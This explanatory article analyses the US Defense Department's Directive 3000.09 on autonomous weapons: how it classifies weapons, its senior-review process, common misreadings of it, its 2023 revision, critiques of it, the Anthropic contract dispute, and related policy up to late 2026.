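# CSIS on Pentagon autonomous weapons policy and military AI norms

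## What does the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons say?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the US military's policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets on their own. The Pentagon issued it in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a longer text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, sets rules for designing and testing all of them, and requires some to pass an extra review by senior officials. It does not ban these weapons or require a person to approve each strike, contrary to a common belief. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 text within 90 days.

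Gregory Allen, formerly of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit research organization in Washington, is among the analysts who have explained the directive to the public. CSIS (2022) announced his move that April from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he had been director of strategy and policy. A year later, CSIS (2023) opened what is now its Wadhwani AI Center, with $5 million from one of its trustees and Allen as director. Allen announced his departure on *The AI Policy Podcast* on April 16, 2026. CSIS takes no policy positions as an institution, and its papers present only their authors' views.

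### Why the Pentagon wrote it

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). No other country had a formal policy on autonomous weapons at the time. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) annotates the revised text clause by clause.

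The drafters had a fairly narrow aim: to make failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement" rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to attack. The Federation of American Scientists highlighted this aim when it reported on the policy the following week, along with the drafters' list of possible causes, which included human error, coding errors, lost communications and enemy cyberattack. To prevent one such accident, the 2012 text required that if an armed drone with a semi-autonomous weapon lost its radio link, the weapon must not pick new targets on its own.

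That aim does not rule out a machine choosing what to attack, and it does not require perfection. The 2023 glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Here, "select" means to identify a target for attack, and "engage" means to attack it.

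An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can fire without anyone's approval, but a person can watch it and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Its software may still search for and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and provide terminal guidance, which steers the weapon through its last stretch to the target. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch also count as semi-autonomous, even though nothing in the missile itself may confine it to the operator's choice. That classification depends partly on crews firing them so that, when the seeker switches on, the chosen target is probably the only one in its field of view.

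The *Defense Primer* (2026) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, matches the three classes to the popular labels of a human "out of", "on" and "in" the loop. It adds that the definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing and attacking targets rather than on the system's technical sophistication.

Allen made the same point in his 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. He argued that the threshold concerns only a weapon's ability to select and engage targets. A Pentagon official had said in 2020 that future hypersonic weapons should use AI to "optimize flight characteristics", and Allen replied that autonomy in guidance and navigation has no bearing on the directive. Whether a weapon uses machine learning does not determine its status either, because ordinary software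 can be enough to find and attack some targets. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), published the day the directive was reissued, quotes an official who agreed that not every autonomous weapon will use AI.

The 2023 directive sets extra requirements for weapons that contain AI, but containing AI does not change a weapon's class. Any such weapon, whatever its class, must meet the Pentagon's five AI Ethical Principles, adopted in 2020. It must also be tested for how robust the AI is and how quickly engineers can reprogram it.

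### Appropriate levels of human judgment

All these weapons, including semi-autonomous ones, must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". This is the directive's central standard, but the glossary does not define it.

The omission is deliberate. In a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions within one weapon. The research service adds that judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. On that view, a commander can exercise all the necessary judgment before launch by deciding which weapon to send, against what, into which area and for how long.

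Other clauses make the standard somewhat more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that have no limits on time or area. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show clearly what the system is doing, and provide a clear way to switch functions on and off. Whoever authorizes or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

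Still, no clause sets a minimum level of human involvement. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, traces much of the confusion over the policy to this phrase and describes applying it as a calculation of risk that changes with the context. That flexibility is useful because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has seconds to respond, while a planner choosing a bridge to destroy may have days. But it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that a given weapon falls short of the standard.

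### From proposal to fielding

A developer first has to establish whether the directive covers the system at all. It covers non-lethal as well as lethal force. The Department of Defense leaves out:

- cyber weapons
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone
- unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance by laser or wire
- mines and unexploded ordnance
- autonomous systems that are not weapons.

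Every weapon the directive covers needs a legal review under domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. It must also be tested in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, and testers must look for unanticipated behavior. These requirements apply whichever purchasing route a program takes. If the system changes after initial operational testing, it must be tested again to confirm that critical safety features still work.

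The next step is to decide whether the weapon also needs senior review. The developer has to document the answer twice, before development and before fielding, and a working group of Pentagon offices can advise. Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or ships, aircraft and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel, the military's word for equipment, and never people.
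3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against materiel.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

Any other autonomous weapon needs three signatures before formal development and three more before fielding. In most programs, formal development starts after the preliminary design review, so early research needs no signature. Fielding means operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

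| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it in the planned use | Controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
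| Time and area | The weapon keeps to the intended limits, breaks off or asks an operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned use account for it | No separate item |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in data, use or surroundings |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly |
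| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the controls are easy to understand |
| AI, if present | Plans exist for meeting the AI Ethical Principles | Use will be consistent with the principles |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

An approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

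In a 2022 CSIS commentary, Allen wrote that perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was is that no part of the department had even tried to pass it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the lack of attempts could be explained equally well by the services not wanting such weapons or wrongly believing that the policy forbade them.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review at the request of any one of the four officials who share the signing. Scharre describes the waiver clause as effectively an escape from the whole approval process, but its wording is narrower than that might suggest. It covers the senior review and the checks in the table, and does not mention the sections that contain the general duties to test a weapon and review its legality. The Department of Defense made this plainer in 2012 by expressly excluding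 the legal review from the waiver. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

### Four weapons, classified

The decades-old Israeli Harpy drone is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon. In its autonomous mode, as Allen's CSIS commentary describes it, the Harpy circles a region for up to nine hours, listens for signals that match an onboard library of enemy radars, homes in on the source and attacks. People choose the region and the kinds of radar but not the particular radar that the drone destroys, and a type of target does not count as a specific target group. A US military service would need both rounds of signatures to develop and field such a drone, because no exemption covers an unsupervised lethal attack.

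A loitering munition is a drone that waits over an area and then destroys its target by flying into it. If an operator picks the target on a screen, the drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, even if it completes its dive after the radio link fails. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, made by the US company AeroVironment, worked roughly like this, according to Just Security.

The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, is a harder case. It can reportedly carry out an entire mission by itself, but its operator makes the final decision on each attack. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on whether the drone has any mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", so an autonomous mode that a service plans to use triggers the review. The directive is much less clear about a capability that exists in the software but that the service promises to leave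 switched off. Commanders must, however, prevent anyone from using or modifying a weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval.

A gun that defends a ship or base against incoming missiles is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if it fires by itself while a sailor or soldier watches and can stop it. It is exempt from senior review if it selects only objects, such as missiles, rockets or aircraft, as targets and the attack is sudden or massed. The exemption would not apply if the service wanted to use the gun offensively or have it select people as targets.

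The hardest of the four cases comes from Just Security. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones at it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. At launch the swarm looks semi-autonomous, because the 2023 glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. The same entry excludes from that term a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank.

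A drone's camera may be unable to tell a tank in the formation a human selected from another of the same model nearby, which weakens the argument that the drones are merely finding the same vehicles again. If the software then attacks whatever tanks it finds in the area, it is attacking a type of target, much as the Harpy does, and the swarm has become an autonomous weapon in flight. *Just Security* considers it unclear whether the swarm should have authority to continue and whether the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

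Scharre regards the definition of a specific target group as the most significant clarification in the 2023 text because it directly affects what counts as an autonomous weapon. The definition excludes the broadest readings, but it sets no limit on how far the group's members may spread or how old the sighting may be, and no minimum confidence level for identifying a vehicle as a member. The rule about breaking off or consulting an operator partly addresses these gaps, but only if the swarm can detect that the formation has dissolved. Consulting an operator also requires a working radio link.

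The Pentagon also has to classify the swarm before anyone knows what the tanks will do, based on how the service intends to use it. A developer who describes the mission as an attack on a chosen formation could plausibly claim the semi-autonomous exemption, while one who plans from the start for the tanks to scatter would have a much weaker claim, even if the two swarms ran identical software.

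## What do people get wrong about the directive, and did the 2023 revision help?

The most common mistake about Directive 3000.09 is to think that it requires a person to approve every attack. Allen tried to correct this in his 2022 CSIS commentary, while the Pentagon was revising the directive, and he asked for four changes. The Pentagon adopted one in full and three in part in the 2023 revision. But the mistake persisted, and in 2026 equally imprecise language appeared in a dispute between the Pentagon and one of its AI suppliers.

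### Two officers and a "moratorium"

In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for countering drones, said the military lacked the authority to take the human "out of the loop", because under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorize the engagement. Allen answered that neither the directive nor any other Pentagon policy contains such a requirement. The 2012 text, then in force, let supervised weapons choose and attack targets other than people, without senior review, when defending crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A gun that shoots down a swarm of drones over a base fits that description closely.

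Pelini had a narrower point that Allen does not acknowledge. The exemption did not cover lethal counter-drone weapons that operate without human supervision, so his office would have needed senior officials' approval to build one. But that requirement was not a ban, and the rule he cited does not exist.

Allen's second example is General Mike Murray, then the four-star head of Army Futures Command, which plans the Army's future weapons. In April 2021 Murray said that for a lethal effect on another human "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". The news outlet Breaking Defense wrongly called this official policy. The 2012 text required senior review for weapons that select people as targets, because its exemption for supervised defenses didn't cover them, but the reviewers could approve them. Murray's words allow a kinder reading than Allen's, though. He was describing where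 he personally drew the line, which could be stricter than the policy required and still be, as he thought it was, "well within our current policies".

The Pelini case worried Allen more. Nearly ten years after the directive came out, an officer responsible for counter-drone technology believed it banned a kind of autonomy that it actually allowed and exempted from review. An office that believed this would presumably ask industry for slower weapons than it could have had. Allen names no program that the Army cancelled or weakened for this reason, so the harm is plausible but nobody has measured it.

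The drafting is partly to blame for the confusion. The Department of Defense's 2012 exemptions listed what certain weapons "may be used" to do. The next paragraph sent everything else to senior officials for approval, but anyone who stopped reading at the list could easily conclude that everything else was banned.

People outside the Pentagon misread the text too. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch called it "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, explains that the supposed time limit was only the ten-year life of every Pentagon directive. She says the two groups were confused in opposite ways, with some outsiders thinking the department was stalling before it built killer robots and some insiders seeing the directive as a bureaucratic barrier. Both groups, however, thought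 the text was more restrictive than it was.

Kahn also suggests that reading the directive as a moratorium helped give rise to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for a ban. The timing makes this doubtful, because Human Rights Watch says it co-founded the campaign in 2012, and the directive appeared only on November 21 of that year.

### Allen's four requests

Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, called the revision "not a major policy change" when it came out in January 2023, Breaking Defense reported. Most of Allen's requests were for clarity rather than new policy, so a modest revision could in principle have met them.

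Allen first wanted the Pentagon to settle what follows from calling a weapon "AI-enabled". A 2021 memo had applied the department's AI principles to "AI-enabled autonomous systems", a term that no policy defined. He asked whether the whole F-35 program, at more than $8.5 billion a year, would count as building AI-enabled weapons if it used machine learning to improve one of the jet's many sensors. The 2023 text partly met his request. It settles the consequences, because its AI rules add duties without changing a weapon's class. The F-35's sensor software would have to meet the principles, but the jet would not become an autonomous weapon. The text doesn't specify how much machine learning makes a system AI-enabled, and it leaves further guidance to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

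Allen's second request concerned retraining. Engineers update a machine-learning model by training it on new data, and they may need to do so often when the enemy or the surroundings change. He warned that requiring a new senior review for each update could turn a formidable barrier into an insurmountable one. He proposed that the reviewers approve the process for producing data and testing updates, and state in advance which new features would require another review. The car industry handles software updates in roughly this way.

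The 2023 directive requires a new review only for substantial changes, such as changes to a weapon's algorithms or targets. Scharre calls this addition particularly consequential. If a seeker was trained to recognize warships, retraining it on pictures of the same ships in fog would probably not need a new review, but teaching it to recognize trucks would, because the target set has changed. Cases in between are unclear because the directive does not mention retraining, and a retrained model may or may not count as a changed algorithm. The test is whether the weapon has left the scope of its earlier approval. The revision therefore partly met this request too, since officials could do much of what Allen proposed by defining that scope carefully the first time, though they are not required to.

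The third was to clarify which features make a weapon autonomous. The revision kept the core definition and added one for "specific target group". That made the boundary clearer but left some cases unsettled, such as the swarm chasing a scattered tank formation. Just Security points to a newer gap involving what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. The directive classifies weapons, but such software may influence an attack without being part of a weapon.

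The Pentagon met the fourth request, to make clear which weapons need senior review. Allen had suggested a diagram in a handbook, and the department put a flowchart in the directive itself. It also created a working group to advise the services and named the office that receives applications. Horowitz told Defense One, in *When May a Robot Kill?*, that he wanted the exemptions to read as exemptions from review "rather than a list of what you can or can't do", which is how people could misread the 2012 wording.

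The revised list of exemptions from senior approval is clearer but also longer. In 2012 a supervised weapon was exempt only if it defended a crewed base or the crewed platform that carried it. The 2023 text allows the weapon to be elsewhere on a network and adds an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" is "doing a ton of work" in the new exemption, since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending the drone. He imagined a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon for self-defense that wanders near enemy tanks. It could open fire without senior approval as long as it did not target people, even though tanks usually have people inside. An operator would still have to supervise the cannon, which limits the example somewhat.

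The 2023 revision's clearer wording did not end the confusion. Two years later, Horowitz (2025) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that three myths persisted: that the directive prohibits some or all autonomous weapons, that it requires a human in the loop, and that it limits research and prototypes. He thought the second was perhaps the most harmful and proposed dropping the "loop" language altogether. His evidence is what he heard from officials and other experts, so it shows that the myths survived but not how common they were.

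His examples show why "loop" is a poor word. The Navy has used the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects ships, since 1980. When too many threats arrive for a sailor to track, the sailor can switch it to automatic. A person has decided that the gun should fire on incoming threats, but nobody approves each burst.

Horowitz extends the argument to a future missile whose camera and software find a target after launch, with no way to call it back. He reasons that a commander has still authorized force and an operator has still fired, much as with today's radar-guided missiles, except that the seeker is smarter. This passes over target selection, the step that matters most to the directive. The missile is semi-autonomous if its seeker follows an aircraft the pilot picked, but if the seeker picks the aircraft, the missile is autonomous and needs senior review, however sound the commander's judgment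 was.

### Has any weapon gone through senior review?

Allen took the absence of applications as a sign that the review is rigorous, but an officer who shared Pelini's belief would not have applied even if the review were easy.

Official statements give little evidence of how strict the review is. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". The outlet saw two possible explanations: no program had the features that trigger a review, or any that did had received a waiver. Timing could also explain it, because the first review comes only when a weapon enters formal development, and in 2023 even the most advanced projects were still experiments. None of these explanations involves a weapon failing the review. Outsiders would need to see at least one application and its result to tell whether the review is strict or has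 just not been used.

After 2019 the Pentagon became less forthcoming. At a briefing for civil society groups on January 30, 2023, an official declined to say whether any weapon had gone through a review. Human Rights Watch quotes the official as saying the department was "constantly having conversations" about how weapons fit the directive. Kahn, writing that March, saw no evidence that a review had taken place.

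In January 2024, Horowitz told Allen at a CSIS event, *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), that getting the approvals was "a huge bureaucratic lift". In 2025 he wrote that the reviews use "a simple checklist" based on existing rules. Both can be true, since a review based on familiar questions may still need signatures from some of the busiest people in the Pentagon. But the second description makes the review sound more like a guarantee that senior officials have looked at a system than an extra safety standard.

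Congress has since asked for the missing record. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 requires an annual report listing every lethal autonomous weapon approved or under review and every waiver of the review, with dates for the approvals and waivers. The first report was due by December 31, 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The following year's act gives the Pentagon 30 days to notify Congress of a waiver and explain its reason and expected duration, according to the legislation database AGORA. Both laws allow classified annexes, so much of what Congress learns may be withheld from the public.

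Just Security wrote in July 2026 that it was aware of no report that the United States had authorized an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but that the Pentagon had never directly ruled out doing so. None of these accounts names a weapon that passed, failed or skipped the review. The claim that the directive sets a high bar therefore rests on its text and the rank of the officials who sign off.

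### Human Rights Watch's objections

This lack of a record is central to the 2023 critique by Human Rights Watch, which made its recommendations jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The group welcomed some changes, such as the new geographic limit on attacks, but judged the directive inadequate. Its reasons go well beyond the misreading of the directive as a moratorium a decade earlier.

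Several of the group's objections concern wording. The 2012 procedures were meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimize failures. The 2023 procedures need only "provide sufficient confidence" of this, a phrase that appears six times in the new text and never in the old. Scharre, who is far friendlier to the policy, agrees that the new wording is softer. The group also objected to "shall" becoming "will", but an official explained that the department's style guide forbids "shall", which seems a good enough reason.

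The change to "unintended engagement" matters more. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target, while the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Suppose a drone correctly attacks an enemy truck and also kills a family walking past. The law of war protects the family in either case. The old definition arguably covers their deaths, but the new one probably does not, because the family was never the target, though an official said the department had meant to broaden the term. A separate new clause partly fills this gap by making reviewers check that a weapon's design accounts for risks to non-targets, but it applies only to weapons that need senior review.

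Other objections concern gaps in the directive. It does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones, or police and border agencies. It allows the weapons to be sold abroad, after which the United States no longer has sole control of them. It does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" or specify who decides what is appropriate.

The deepest disagreement is over whether any autonomous weapons should be banned. Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that by their nature select and attack targets without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest to keep them under such control. It counted more than 70 countries that considered a treaty of prohibitions and restrictions necessary and urgent. The directive allows the military to build and use an autonomous weapon that targets people if three officials approve it twice and it passes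 legal review. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary can waive the officials' review.

Allen told Defense One in 2023 that the Pentagon wants "a high bar both procedurally and technically" for autonomous weapons, "but not a ban". The case for this position is partly military. Allen told Horowitz a year later that once the enemy jams a remotely piloted weapon's radio link, the weapon is either useless or autonomous. Kahn adds that outright bans tend to lump different technologies together and so leave loopholes. Horowitz objects to "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet.

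These are good reasons not to ban all autonomous weapons, but weaker reasons not to ban those that target people. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine proving that software can recognize ships and planes than that it can attack individual people accurately, let alone judge whether a person is a combatant. He would let testing and review decide whether such a weapon is acceptable, while Human Rights Watch would not leave that decision to reviewers. A better review will not satisfy anyone who objects in principle to a machine choosing whom to kill. For everyone else, the strength of the case against a ban depends on how strict the review is, which the public so far has no way to check.

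### The Anthropic dispute

In February 2026 the debate moved from policy papers to a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The two had signed a $200 million deal in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

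Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws a timeline from the later court opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and the company refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

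The two sides were arguing over "fully autonomous" weapons, a category the directive does not contain. Its autonomous weapons include supervised ones such as the Phalanx in automatic mode. Anthropic's contract terms, as the court quoted them, used another phrase, barring "lethal autonomous warfare". It is unclear whether that would cover Claude ranking targets for an officer who approves each strike. Under the directive, such a weapon would be semi-autonomous at most.

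The Pentagon's best argument is that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. According to Eastman (2026) in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the Pentagon's central point is that it need not rely on a company whose restrictions could interfere with essential missions. The directive strengthens this argument because the government already has its own tests, legal reviews and accountable officials for these weapons.

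It also strengthens Anthropic's argument. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or set a minimum of human involvement. The deputy secretary can waive senior review, and the Pentagon can rewrite the whole policy, as NSPM-11 ordered it to begin doing that June. A supplier that wants lasting assurance about autonomy therefore needs a contract term, because "any lawful use" doesn't provide it. Whether Anthropic should have insisted on such a term is a separate question from whether the government could punish it for doing so. Anthropic lost on the second question in a federal appeals court in September. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the majority's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks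 D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

Allen and his CSIS colleague Matt Mande covered the standoff as it happened. Their February 25 podcast episode, *Inside Anthropic's Standoff with the Pentagon*, went through the best arguments for each side and the possible consequences of the threats to apply the supply chain label and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. A second episode, *Anthropic Goes to Court While Claude Goes to War in Iran*, followed on March 11.

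Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one of them unlawful. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2-1, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a national security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. He relied on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch, and three cases are few to forecast from. A victory might also come too late to restore the work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September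 11 the Pentagon was already on course to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

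## Have the rules held as the United States promoted them abroad and bought drones in bulk?

The written rules appear to have survived so far. In early December 2026, three months after the deadline in NSPM-11, no replacement for the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 was publicly known. But most posts are vacant in the Pentagon division that promotes the department's AI principles, while the department has set up a series of organizations to field drones faster. Abroad, dozens of countries endorsed a US-led declaration with similar principles, though China and Russia did not.

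### The Political Declaration

The State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, three weeks after the Pentagon reissued the directive. It lists good practices that governments can endorse but creates no legal obligations. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its high-consequence uses, train the people who operate it and test it throughout its service life. They also say they will have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is broader than the directive because it covers all military AI, including software for logistics and intelligence, but it does not prohibit any weapons.

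After consulting other governments, the United States issued a revised text that November. It dropped the February text's call for states to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. It also replaced the call for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's central standard, with a call for only "appropriate care".

Neither deletion changed what the US military may do. The directive still contains its own standard, and the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The changes may have made the text easier to endorse, since states without nuclear weapons had little reason to sign up to rules for using them. But the deleted passages were the two that dealt most directly with human control.

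By late 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, named China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan as countries that had not signed. None of the five had joined a year later.

A voluntary norm has some advantages over a treaty. Governments can agree on it quickly and revise it as the technology changes, and a defense ministry with no AI policy gets a template for one. It also avoids the problem of verifying compliance. Arms inspectors can count missiles, but the difference between a drone that waits for an operator to pick a target and one that picks its own may be only a software setting.

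The first argument for a treaty is that the declaration rules out little. A state can endorse it and still build an autonomous weapon that targets people, as long as it reviews and tests the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) found even the directive inadequate, and the declaration is less demanding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026. A ban would give other governments a definite standard to hold a violator to, and it can influence countries that never join. The United States did not join the 1997 treaty banning landmines, for example, but restricted its own use of them for long periods.

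Neither approach solves the refusal of some countries to take part. Russia has opposed a treaty too, and a ban that only careful militaries obeyed could put those militaries at a disadvantage. The disadvantage would be smaller if the ban covered only weapons that target people, because the most important targets in a war with China would probably be ships, aircraft and missiles.

It is unclear whether the present US administration still supports the declaration. It does not appear to have formally withdrawn, but the White House did not mention the declaration in NSPM-11, even though the memorandum is addressed to the secretary of state, among others. The memorandum's only diplomatic task is a strategy for working with allies on threats from foreign AI. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to join a separate declaration at a military AI summit in A Coruña, Spain. That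 refusal is only indirect evidence of the administration's position on the earlier declaration, but the summit was an obvious occasion to promote its predecessor's norms if it wanted to.

### Replicator

In August 2023, six months after the declaration's launch, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a Pentagon plan to buy autonomous systems in far larger numbers. Hicks had approved the revised directive that January, and had run CSIS's international security program before joining the Pentagon. She aimed to keep pace with China by fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap, expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She wanted the military to make more use of platforms that are, as Bajak quotes her, "small, smart, cheap, and many".

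The first system the Pentagon named was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition. Later it added Anduril's Altius-600 and two small reconnaissance drones, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. It also chose uncrewed boats and kept some selections secret. A second phase began in 2024 and covered defenses against small drones.

Replicator missed its target. Public accounts put deliveries by August 2025 in the hundreds rather than the thousands. An exact figure is hard to give because part of the list of drones was secret and because the total depends on whether a drone is counted when it is ordered, delivered or ready for a unit to use. Some of the drones were models that the services already planned to buy, and these could count toward Replicator's total even if the program only sped up their purchase.

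There is no public evidence that any Replicator weapon went through senior review, and most of the known ones probably did not need to. The directive does not cover the unarmed reconnaissance drones, and it exempts from senior review a Switchblade whose operator picks the target and most supervised defenses against drones. The more likely candidates for review were the Altius, if a service planned to use an autonomous mode, and the software the Pentagon commissioned to coordinate drone swarms. When Bajak asked in November 2023 whether the Pentagon was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon, a spokeswoman would not say.

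Replicator had at most two years to deliver thousands of drones, which gave officials a reason to avoid the question. Given the bureaucratic burden that Horowitz described at CSIS, a program on that schedule would tend to favor weapons that did not need six signatures. If so, the review influenced what the Pentagon bought even if no one applied for it. That would fit Allen's view that the process is demanding, but it would also mean that Replicator never tested how well the process works.

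Allen described a different obstacle when he discussed Replicator with Bajak of the Associated Press. He said the Pentagon was still struggling to adopt the advances from the previous breakthrough in machine learning. He made the comment in that interview, not in a CSIS publication. The shortfall in deliveries is consistent with his explanation, but slow factories and uncertain funding could also have caused it.

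### From Replicator to a new command

The Pentagon later moved Replicator's work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is under US Special Operations Command. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that at the start of July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added another layer, a manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the top of the department.

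In a speech at Quantico, Virginia, on September 30, Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Combatant commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as cyber operations. They normally rely on the Army, Navy and other services to buy equipment and train people, but Hegseth wants this one to have "service-like authorities."

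The team building the command is called Project Agincourt, after the battle in which English longbows defeated a larger French army. Its chief executive is Owen West, on leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. A one-page memo that West and his deputy issued on November 30 sets these target dates, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*:

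| Target date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 4, 2026 | Send guidance to the joint force and direct the services on career fields for robotics |
| December 31, 2026 | Confer with Congress on authority to buy equipment and act like a service |
| January 7, 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| October 1, 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but the memo says that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could therefore set up much of the organization without a new law.

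None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns Directive 3000.09, testing or senior review. The directive would still apply to the command's weapons, because it applies across the department. But a command whose mission is to field uncrewed weapons quickly will have a strong incentive to classify them as exempt, and a four-star commander would have more influence in disputes over exemptions than Replicator's managers did. Having a single buyer could, however, make oversight easier, because reviewers would deal with one headquarters instead of scattered programs. Which effect is stronger will depend on the text of the directive, and President Trump had ordered a new one in June.

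### The order to rewrite the directive

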